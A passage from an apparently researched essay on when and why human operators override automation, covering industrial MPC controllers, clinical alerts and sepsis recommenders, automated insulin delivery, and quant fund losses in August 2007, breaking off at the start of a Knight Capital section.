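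The curve would also help the operator catch a controller that is wrong. Suppose the level is high because a feedwater valve has stuck open, so the drum really is filling. The controller treats the rise as swell and predicts a level of +30 mm after one minute, but the gauge still reads +60 mm or more. The operator then has a good reason to intervene, after waiting only a minute. A display that also compared water flow in with steam flow out could reveal the fault sooner, provided its readings did not depend on the same faulty equipment.

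### Why operators switch these controllers off

Forbes and colleagues give an example from paper-making, where steam pressure in two sections of a dryer controls the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and the steam pressure in one section reaches its limit. Two separate controllers would bring the first reading back to target and leave the second one off. An MPC controller lets the first reading fall below target because this brings the second one closer to its own. This looks like an overreaction to an operator used to separate controllers.

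Showing this operator the next steam setting would explain very little, because it would not reveal that the other section has no spare steam pressure. Forbes and colleagues recommend that displays highlight the limits constraining the controller, as well as the values it predicts. They also suggest discussing examples of unexpected but correct moves with operators. Their advice therefore treats not knowing the controller's next action as only part of the problem.

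They warn that an operator may switch the controller off each time its moves make no sense, and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift. Another operator may hand over all responsibility and blame every later problem on the controller. The same lack of understanding can thus lead one person to override the controller by mistake and another to accept its moves without checking them.

Operators also have good reasons to switch MPC off. Boder, who spent a career installing such controllers, lists many real faults in *Switching off*. The model may no longer match the plant, or the engineers may have left out an important limit or set the priorities wrongly. Some operators were never trained on the controller, and Boder thinks it reasonable for them to turn it off. Others prefer manual control, as some drivers dislike cruise control. A preview could help the untrained operators and might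 expose an outdated model, but it would do little for people who prefer to run the plant themselves.

Large controllers are also hard for operators to follow because they coordinate so many variables, and when one part works badly, operators tend to switch off the whole controller. Forbes and colleagues point out that several small controllers are easier to judge, and that operators can turn one off while the others keep working. Using small controllers loses some of the benefit of optimising everything together, which is the kind of trade Bainbridge recommended.

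These accounts come from engineers who build or install controllers and who may be inclined to blame operators. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (2020), agree that correct moves can seem unintuitive. But they note that after faults or disturbances, the controller's moves can be completely inappropriate, so operators need to override them. They found few studies that measured operators' difficulties. To make such studies possible, they built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, and software that logs every keystroke and mouse movement.

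### What the uptime figures leave out

The closest thing to a measured override rate is uptime, the share of time a controller is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites average uptimes of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants, both as reported in a 2002 article. These averages are equivalent to controllers being off for about three and a half and five and a half hours a day, respectively.

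The figures do not show how much of that time followed from mistaken overrides. A controller may be off because an instrument has failed, the plant is under maintenance or an operator distrusts it. Uptime also does not measure how often operators switch controllers off. One operator who switches a controller off for a week lowers uptime far more than ten operators who each do so for five minutes.

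In the same article, David Shook estimates that 25% of MPC applications fail within months, and that another 40% fail within about three years because they lack support and monitoring. Shook was chief technical officer of a company that supplied monitoring software, so he had a commercial interest in that explanation. He also says operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes towards limits they find illogical or don't understand, but he gives no figure for how often this happens.

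Overrides don't always show up in uptime figures. Operators set the range within which an MPC controller may move each valve, and they can narrow that range until the controller has almost no freedom but still counts as switched on. Boder calls this clamping and says it is the most common problem he has seen. At one refinery, where a large optimisation program had been off for quite a while, he found that operators had gradually clamped most of the limits on the controllers beneath it. Nearly all of those controllers had no room left to move, so the program had nothing to optimise.

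A plant could separate mistaken overrides from justified ones by recording who switched off or clamped what, and why, and then asking engineers to judge the controller's planned moves against the evidence available at the time. Higher controller uptime or fewer overrides could just mean that operators had stopped catching faults.

### What the MPC Elucidator showed

The best-documented attempt to make MPC easier to supervise is a display called the MPC Elucidator. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) first analysed what operators must do to monitor, diagnose and adjust these controllers. They found that existing displays supported this work poorly because they spread tables of numbers over several pages.

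MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides on the case, reproduces one of the old pages, for a temperature at a refinery. The page lists the current value (579.3), the predicted value (579.36), a "future" value (579.38) and the eventual steady value (581.36) among about two dozen other settings. The old page therefore contained a preview, but operators had to find the numbers and imagine the curve. Few people could do that for the whole plant, which had 20 to 30 such variables and 6 to 8 valves.

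The patent, by three of the Elucidator's four designers, describes a single screen with three areas:

- An overview shows the recent trend of each variable as a small line, flat when the variable is steady and sloped or curved when it is changing. An unusual pattern stands out without any reading of numbers.
- A table shows how strongly each valve affects each controlled quantity. Small gauges beside it show how close every variable is to its limits.
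- A detail view draws the history of one variable and continues the line into the future with the controller's prediction.

The detail view also lets operators test a change before they make it. An operator moves a limit on the gauge and presses "What If", and the controller calculates new predictions without acting on them. The operator can then enter the change or restore the old limit. The Starliner controllers lacked this ability to test an intervention in advance.

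Several features address clamping. The gauges show the operators' limits inside the wider limits that engineers consider safe, so a needlessly narrow range is easy to see. A counter subtracts the number of quantities the controller must hold at a limit or target from the number of valves still free to move. If the result is negative, the controller can't hold them all. A log records each limit change and prompts the operator for a reason. An accurate count of overrides would need this kind of record.

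Guerlain and colleagues present the Elucidator as a design case study. They argue that good displays can make advanced automation less complex to operate and easier to understand. This does not establish whether the Elucidator led operators to switch off fewer controllers that were right or catch more that were wrong. The design also combines a forecast with limits, trends and a what-if tool, so even if operators improved a lot, we could not tell how much the forecast contributed.

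Later designers have faced much the same displays. *Building an Effective Operator Interface for Complex Apc Applications* describes screens at ExxonMobil Chemical's ethylene plants and predicts that presenting key data well will keep controllers in service for longer. It emphasises the limits currently holding back production, because operators most want to know these. In 2023, *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, by Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, still described industry's tools as awkward, static tables. It proposed interactive heatmaps that use colour to show how variables affect one another. These make it easier to trace why a controller has settled where it has, so they deal more with reasons than with next actions.

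### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated pasteuriser

Psychologists have studied the choice between automatic and manual control in a simulated plant that pasteurises juice or milk. Participants run pumps and a heater, hand some of them to automatic controllers, and take them back when they wish. The experimenters can introduce faults and ask participants how much they trust each controller.

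Muir and Moray used this task in 1996 and found that participants tended to use the automation when they trusted it and to work by hand when they didn't. Signs of incompetence lowered trust even when they didn't harm the plant's output. If the same is true of refinery operators, a right move that merely looks incompetent could reduce their trust in the controller, and they might later override it over something unrelated.

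Muir and Moray also reported that trust grows in stages. People rely first on faith, then on how dependable the machine has proved, and finally on how predictable it is. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, training undergraduates on a simulated pasteuriser and exposing them to various errors, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, records the attempt as a failure to reproduce the original result. The order of stages is therefore too uncertain to guide display design or to show that previews matter most to experienced operators.

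Lee and Moray added a second attitude, the operator's confidence in working by hand. In their pasteuriser experiments, operators trusted the controller less after faults, and their choice between automatic and manual control depended on how that trust compared with their self-confidence. In the simplest version of this idea, an operator uses the automation when trust exceeds self-confidence and otherwise takes over.

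An operator can override a controller she trusts if she trusts herself more. Suppose she rates the controller at 7 out of 10 and herself at 8. She will tend to take over, and whether she should depends on which of them is better at the task. A preview that raised her trust in the controller to 9 would reverse her choice even if the controller was worse than she was. It would be better to let her compare the controller's results with her own over many similar situations, because that could correct both ratings. Shadow running allows this comparison without putting the plant at risk.

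Experiments with simulated juice plants are limited evidence about refineries. The participants were undergraduates who were not responsible for a real plant's safety, and they had a few hours of practice rather than years of running a plant by hand. The experiments support trust and self-confidence as causes of overrides. But they studied trust after faults and did not vary how much of the controller's next action people could see, so they cannot show how much the controller's opacity contributes to them.

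### Mixed results from nuclear control rooms

Studies with nuclear plant operators come closer to testing displays. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports a series of experiments on whether operators perform better when they can see what the automation is doing. The experiments found benefits for automation that controls individual components, such as a pump or a valve. The third experiment, which tested automation that carries out the steps of a procedure, did not reproduce those benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about applying the transparency principle to automation that acts more like an agent.

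This result gives some reason to doubt that showing operators the plan is enough. A procedure has a known order of steps, so its next action should be easier to display than an MPC controller's. One possible explanation is that operators supervising a procedure must follow both its progress and the state of the whole plant, and more information about one takes attention from the other. That would fit the experiment Bainbridge cited, in which checking a computer added to operators' work. But the failure to replicate could also have come from the particular display or tasks.

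The nuclear studies tested automation transparency, which is broader than action previews. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) use the term to mean making visible the automation's responsibilities, abilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. A display could improve performance by showing any of these. The three also caution that trust has many sources besides what a system discloses, so designers should not assume that more information will correct operators' trust.

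### When waiting improves the result

In the boiler example, an operator who waited a minute could learn whether the level was falling as predicted. Researchers studying robot swarms have found that waiting can also improve the result directly. Robots in a swarm coordinate by following simple local rules, such as matching the direction of their neighbours. After a command, the swarm needs time to settle, and a new command sent too early can disrupt it.

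Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this effect in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. It contradicts the usual assumption that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it. Suppose a scattered swarm is drawing together and an operator wants it to pass through a gap. If the order comes after 5 seconds, the robots are still far apart and need another 60, for a total of 65 seconds. If it comes after 20 seconds, they have gathered and need only 30 more, for a total of 50. If it comes after 40 seconds, they still need 30, so the total rises to 70. The best time to give the order is therefore after some delay, but not too much.

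In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rates of change are proportional to the system's state and inputs. They also gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to issue a command. People are poor at estimating that time, so the researchers suggested that software could calculate it for them.

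Displays can help people judge the timing themselves. Walker and colleagues had operators guide a swarm to find targets while a delay slowed communication. The delay impaired their control, but a display that predicted the swarm's behaviour helped to remove this effect. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment in which people changed a swarm's shape. They could learn to come close to the best timing, and did better when the display showed how far the robots had come towards agreement.

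Of the work on process control and swarms described here, these experiments most directly support showing operators what automation is about to do. But they measured how well people directed a swarm towards new goals, not how often people overrode actions that were right. The commands were often sensible but given too early. A plant operator can make the same kind of mistake by correcting a temperature before the controller's last move has had time to change it.

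A display for such an operator would need to show when the last move should take effect and how long it is safe to wait. An operator who knew only when the move should take effect might wait while a tank overflowed. Waiting helps only while the automation is working and the plant is well within its safe limits, and a controller's forecast may be wrong about both if its model no longer fits the plant.

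## Clinical decision support: overridden alerts and treatment recommendations

Hospitals keep better records of overrides than refineries, which rarely record why an operator switched off a controller. Prescribing software logs its alerts, and reviewers can check patients' notes to judge whether the doctor was right to override them. This software, known as clinical decision support, usually proposes a change and leaves the decision to a doctor or nurse, who overrides it by going ahead without the change. Because the screen shows the proposed change, few of these overrides can be due to not knowing the software's next action. The main exception is advice on a course of treatment, where the screen shows the first dose but not the later ones.

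### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and displays an alert if it finds a conflict. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers overrode 60% of them, even though the alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant ones. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 32% inappropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

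Results were worse for alerts about kidney function. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts, and reviewers judged 71% of a sample of 289 overrides inappropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved patients whose kidney function had only dipped or fluctuated below a drug's threshold.

If the reviewed overrides were typical, prescribers mistakenly overrode about 19% of all interaction alerts and 55% of all kidney alerts. The rate of mistaken overrides was almost three times as high for kidney alerts, although the overall override rates differed by only 18 percentage points. These estimates are rough because the first sample came from the heaviest overriders and the two sets of reviewers used different criteria.

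A high override rate can reflect good judgement. If 10 of every 100 alerts matter, a doctor who overrides exactly the other 90 makes no mistakes. A doctor who overrides 90 at random has the same 90% override rate but will dismiss about 9 of the 10 that matter.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (August 2026) reports that at one specialist hospital, which grades its alerts by importance, 97% of mandatory alerts stopped the order, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. About two-thirds of all alerts did not stop the order, and most of those were reminders. The 97% does not measure trust either, since doctors may obey a mandatory alert because it is hard to get past.

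Counts of accepted alerts can overstate how often doctors follow them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert later placed the same order again, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

### What the alerts leave out

Doctors often override an alert because they have, or want to get, information about the patient that the software lacks. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They were postponing a decision until they knew more, although some may have picked whichever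 reason closed the alert fastest.

Override rates also vary with the patient's drug history. One health system's software alerts doctors when they prescribe certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break those drugs down. Figures in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) imply that doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and 4% when the patient had not. The doctors probably relied on the patient having tolerated the drug, but past tolerance doesn't make the next dose safe. The comparison also doesn't show which overrides were right.

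Other alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that reminds doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It appears if they open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it.

Doctors who see too many useless alerts may stop reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue. False alarms can cause similar distrust in pilots, and frequent approval prompts can tire people who supervise AI agents. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) cites override rates above 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit, even for alerts that could prevent harm. A doctor who overrides from habit has not judged the advice, so adding a forecast or a longer explanation to each alert would not help, but removing useless alerts might.

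### Why a sepsis recommender's dose can look odd

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It also causes low blood pressure, which doctors treat with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines leave much of the choice to the doctor, and experts disagree about how much of each to give and when.

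The best-known system for recommending these doses is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding which actions lead to the best result in the long run. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt it from the records of 18,143 patients. The system works in four steps:

1. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, based on vital signs, test results and similar data.
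2. It defines 25 possible treatments by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
3. It estimates from the records where each treatment tends to lead from each state.
4. It calculates the value of each treatment in each state and recommends the one with the highest value.

Leaving out the discount that such models usually apply to later rewards, the value of a treatment is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

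Here s is the patient's present state, a is the treatment, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the patient is in state s′ four hours later. V(s′) is 100 if the patient has survived to the end of the stay, −100 if the patient has died, and otherwise the highest Q available in s′. The value of a dose therefore assumes that the best treatment will follow.

Suppose the system compares two treatments for a patient with low blood pressure.

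| Treatment now | Chance that pressure holds for four hours | Value if it holds | Value if it falls | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large amount of fluid | 90% | 60 | 20 | 56 |
| A low dose of vasopressor | 80% | 80 | 20 | 68 |

Fluid is more likely than the vasopressor to keep blood pressure up for the next four hours, so a doctor looking only that far ahead would choose fluid. The system recommends the vasopressor because the extra fluid would make later treatment harder.

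That recommendation may depend on what the doctor does next. If the patient needs a little fluid in the following block and the doctor gives none, the 80 might drop to 40. The value of starting with the vasopressor would then be 36, which is worse than giving fluid at the start. A doctor who can't see the later steps might reject a good first dose, or accept it and then leave out the later treatment it depends on.

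Previewing those steps is harder than previewing an industrial controller's moves, which are already planned in sequence. The AI Clinician's later doses depend on how the patient responds, so a preview would have to branch, for example to more fluid if blood pressure holds and more vasopressor if it falls. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that future systems could project patients' states and outcomes under different treatment sequences, but note that some such methods need an accurate model of how patients change.

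Even a good preview could not show that the recommended dose was right. The system learns from what doctors did, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that records only partly capture. Suppose doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look worse than their test results suggest, and more of those patients die. A model trained on the test results could wrongly learn that vasopressors are harmful.

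For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (May 2026) advises treating most such recommendations as hypotheses. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals had adopted none of these sepsis treatment recommenders as of April 2026. A doctor who rejects such a recommendation may be right, so researchers can't assume the rejection was a mistaken override.

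### Following part of the advice

In the 2023 study, 24 intensive care clinicians used the rebuilt recommender to treat four patients drawn from real records. They treated the first without AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw which measurements had determined the patient's state, and for the fourth, they saw a chart ranking five treatments. The researchers chose moments when the recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done.

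The clinicians' decisions fully matched the recommendation about 42% of the time when they could see it and 33% when they couldn't. The second figure is only 8 of 24 decisions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians found the AI more useful when it came with an explanation but were no more likely to follow it. They all saw the displays in the same order, so practice may also have affected their ratings.

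Seven clinicians ignored the advice, three either followed or rejected it as a whole, and two always accepted some part of it. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, which means accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or delaying others. One agreed that a small dose of vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. That change could have made the treatment worse if the recommended dose was the first step of a good sequence, or protected the patient if the recommendation was wrong.

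These clinicians did not know the later plan, and some would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours and wanted to check the patient's response sooner. They also lacked reasons for the advice. One could not see why a blood test result, rather than a pressure measurement, had influenced it. Eleven said they would gather information at the bedside that the AI did not have, for example by raising the patient's legs to test whether more fluid would help. But seeing the exact dose could also put clinicians off. One compared a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

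Sivaraman's 2026 study tested something closer to an action preview. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training planned treatment for four complex patients, and some displays let them select a plan and see the outcomes of similar patients who had received it. Some doctors used these forecasts to choose between plans, and some felt free to follow their usual practice when the forecasts showed no difference. But many rejected forecasts that favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors, because these conflicted with their own view of the patient. These doctors lacked an explanation for the forecast.

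Just mentioning a treatment also influenced the doctors. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose displays mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six doctors without AI. Nine of the 12 then gave them. Nobody knows whether that was the right choice, so the result shows that a display can change decisions, but not that it improves them.

### Explanations and unsafe doses

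Explaining an AI's recommendation to doctors does not necessarily change what they prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer. Seeing the dose recommended by an AI system called the AI Clinician shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with those of doctors who had no advice. When doctors also saw the five measurements that best explained the recommendation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the advice. The experiment could not measure mistaken overrides because there was no agreed right dose.

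Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured both kinds of error, stopping a safe dose and allowing a dangerous one. They had 38 doctors treat six patients each in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. The researchers invented the AI's advice and made some of the recommended doses dangerously high or low. For each hourly dose, they asked whether the doctor would stop it if it were about to be given automatically.

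| Recommended dose | Doctor would let it run | Doctor would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (152 trials) | 71% | 29% |
| Unsafe (76 trials) | 17% | 83% |

These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a bias (c) of about −0.2, so doctors could distinguish safe from unsafe doses fairly well and leaned slightly towards overriding. In the paper's summary, 92% of doctors rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes those who asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% for safe advice excludes them.

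The doctors stopped 29% of the safe doses even though they could see exactly what the machine would do over the next hour, so not knowing its next action cannot explain these overrides. Some may have reasonably preferred another dose, since a safe dose was not necessarily the best one. Doctors who had the same information about a patient chose widely different doses even before they saw any advice.

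A third of the doses in this experiment were unsafe, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 5% were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, then of every 1,000 doses they would stop about 276 safe ones and 42 unsafe ones, so about 87% of their overrides would be mistaken. But if missing an unsafe dose did ten times as much harm as stopping a safe one, overriding would still prevent more harm than it caused.

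Nineteen of these doctors wore working eye-tracking glasses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that the doctors looked at the AI screen more often when a dose was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704. Almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation and very few to the four explanations beside it. One explanation forecast how changing the dose would affect the patient's short-term risk of death, but the doctors did not clearly turn to it when the dose was unsafe. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a real difference. It also could not test the forecast alone, because all four explanations appeared together.

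### A sepsis warning in daily use

Hospitals have more readily adopted software that warns of sepsis than software that recommends doses to treat it. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates whether a patient is developing sepsis and asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss its alert. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a hospital in the northeastern United States. The researchers' listed affiliations include a company, Bayesian Health. People who had abandoned the system would not have qualified for an interview.

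None of the clinicians fully understood the model, and they did not think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They wanted evidence that it worked, including on patients like theirs, and they learned how it behaved by using it and talking to colleagues. They also wanted to check alerts against signs they could see at the bedside. After early feedback, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. The clinicians therefore needed evidence of reliability and the patient's context more than the next action or the reason for the alert.

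Waiting for such signs loses some of the benefit of an early warning. But a correct warning before any symptoms appear can look like a false alarm, just as adding water to a boiler that seems too full can look like a mistake. Clinicians said they might act on such a warning if clinical trials supported it, or if they had dismissed similar alerts and later found that the patients had sepsis. Comparing early warnings with later diagnoses during shadow running could provide that experience.

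Across five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. They kept responding even though they did not confirm most of the alerts, which is further evidence that a high override rate does not imply distrust. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. However, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) notes that the study was observational and can't show that the alerts caused the difference. Patients who get a quick response may differ from the others in ways that also affect survival.

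A rival system, the Epic Sepsis Model, has had a worse reception. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers used data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, so many of its correct alerts probably came after doctors already suspected an infection. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024) said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment or interrupted urgent work. They said they also dismissed alerts about patients they were already evaluating for sepsis, which does no harm even when the alert is correct.

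Other clinicians have asked for explanations. Those in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted to know how developers had built a model and which factors went into its predictions. HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (July 2026) wanted to see why software had flagged a patient, and preferred to use it alongside their own judgement before relying on it. Nagendran's experiments suggest that what clinicians say would earn their trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation will change what a doctor does.

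### Insulin systems that forecast glucose

People with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin delivery supervise a system in which a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Many of these systems use model predictive control, which is also common in refineries. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes one called CamAPS FX, which calculates insulin needs for the next 2.5 to 4 hours and adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes. Another, Omnipod 5, gives tiny doses every five minutes based on current and projected glucose.

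Users of automated insulin delivery systems can mistakenly override them by taking extra insulin for high glucose that the algorithm is already treating. Insulin takes hours to work fully, so the reading may stay high after the algorithm has delivered enough. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* (2024) advises against manual corrections with CamAPS FX unless there has been a problem such as a blocked infusion set, the part that carries insulin into the body.

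The "active insulin" figure on the CamAPS FX screen could encourage such corrections, because it leaves out insulin that the algorithm has delivered. Suppose a user's glucose is 12 mmol/l, the target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 3. The algorithm has already delivered one extra unit that has yet to act, but the screen shows no active insulin, so the user takes two units to reach the target. Together, the three units could lower glucose to 3 mmol/l, which is dangerously low, unless the algorithm cuts later doses in time. The user does not know what the algorithm has already done or what it will do next. Turning the phone sideways gives a more realistic view of the insulin still at work.

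Some apps, such as the one for the open-source system Loop, also show users a curve of their predicted glucose. Loop bases its doses on this prediction, as *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* explains. In principle, a user who sees glucose heading back to target has less reason to intervene, but no one appears to have measured whether seeing the forecast reduces needless corrections.

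CamAPS FX also lets users influence the algorithm without overriding it. *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off* describes two settings. Boost makes the algorithm calculate doses as if the user needed about 35% more insulin, and Ease-off makes it deliver less. The algorithm still adjusts each dose to the glucose reading, so using Boost by mistake should do less harm than giving a fixed manual dose by mistake.

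A trial could randomly assign users to see or not see the forecast, then compare how often they made corrections that led to low glucose. It would also need to count how often they failed to act when insulin delivery had stopped. If an infusion set is blocked, the algorithm may predict a fall in glucose based on insulin that never reached the body. A user who trusts that forecast may wait too long unless, as in the boiler example, they notice that the reading isn't changing as predicted.

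## Automated trading and inventory systems: what overrides cost

Traders and retailers can often calculate what an override cost them. A fund can work out what its shares would have earned if it had kept them, and a retailer can block its managers' changes on half its products and compare the profits. Doctors rarely learn what difference an override made, because nobody knows how the patient would have done on the other treatment. The best measurements come from retail, although the largest losses happened on the stock market.

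### August 2007: cutting positions after days of losses

By 2007 many hedge funds let computer models choose their shares. A typical fund bought hundreds of shares that its model rated as cheap and sold short (borrowed and sold) an equal value of shares that it rated as expensive. When the whole market rose or fell, gains on one side were meant to roughly offset losses on the other. In the week of 6 August, several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses, although the wider market rose on the first two days of losses.

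The funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight of share i is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R̄) / N

where Rᵢ is the share's return the day before, R̄ is the average return and N is the number of shares. If one of two shares rose 3% and the other fell 1%, the average is 1%, so the weights are −1% and +1%. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back. It loses when they keep moving the same way, for example because a large seller hasn't finished selling.

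Funds also borrowed to magnify their returns. Khandani and Lo assumed leverage of 8 to 1, so each dollar of capital supported four dollars of shares bought and four dollars sold short.

| Date in August 2007 | Return without extra borrowing | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

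Including Monday's small gain, the strategy lost only 1.72% over the week at 8-to-1 leverage. Funds that had cut their positions by Friday missed part of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund suddenly sold a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses on Thursday. By Friday the selling had ended, and prices rebounded.

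Borrowing could turn a loss into a forced sale. Suppose a fund started Tuesday with $100 million of capital, $400 million of shares bought and $400 million sold short. If it kept positions of that size, its capital would have fallen to $73 million by Thursday evening, and the ratio of positions to capital would have risen from 8 to 1 to 11 to 1. A lender that capped the ratio at 8 to 1 would have forced the fund to close more than a quarter of its positions, even if its manager still trusted the model.

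Some managers may have had a choice. The table shows the same fund's capital on Friday evening, in millions of dollars, ignoring trading costs and the effect of the fund's own sales on prices. The last column shows what the capital would have been if Friday had brought the same loss as Thursday.

| What the manager did | Friday as it happened | Friday as bad as Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Kept positions at full size | 96 | 61 |
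| Halved them on Wednesday evening | 90 | 73 |
| Closed them on Wednesday evening | 84 | 84 |
| Closed them on Thursday evening | 73 | 73 |

Closing positions on Thursday evening turned out to be the worst choice, but nobody knew that at the time. If the only possibilities for Friday were the rebound and a second bad day, holding on was the better bet only if the chance of a rebound was above about one in three. A second bad day would also have left the fund with leverage of 13 to 1, which its lenders might not have allowed. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". It made sense for each fund alone, but so many funds did it at once that they deepened one another's losses.

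The models were probably right about which shares were cheap, since prices recovered so fast, but they were wrong about risk. The strategy's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations by 2006 volatility, which should almost never happen. A manager who saw such a loss had good reason to think that the model was missing something, and it was. The historical data did not show how many funds held the same shares, or what would happen if they all sold. Cutting positions was therefore not clearly a mistaken override, even for managers who acted freely. Khandani and Lo could not tell from outside how many managers acted freely.

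Khandani and Lo (2011) used more detailed data in a follow-up, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, and found that the disruption began in July and lasted until the end of the year. They identified two bursts of selling, on 1 August and on the morning of 6 August, before the worst losses. From 8 August, firms that normally profit by standing ready to buy and sell also withdrew their money, which left fewer buyers for anyone who had to sell.

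Difficulty seeing the models' next actions explains little of this. Managers could have their models list the next trades, but they couldn't see how much other funds still had to sell. Khandani and Lo mention a preview meant for the market rather than the operator, the "sunshine" trade, in which a seller announces a large sale in advance. Buyers then know the seller isn't acting on secret bad news, so prices move less. A fund in trouble might not dare to do this, since rivals could sell ahead of it.

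### Knight Capital: a fix that spread the fault

The automation was wrong at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by changing the system without foreseeing what it would do next.

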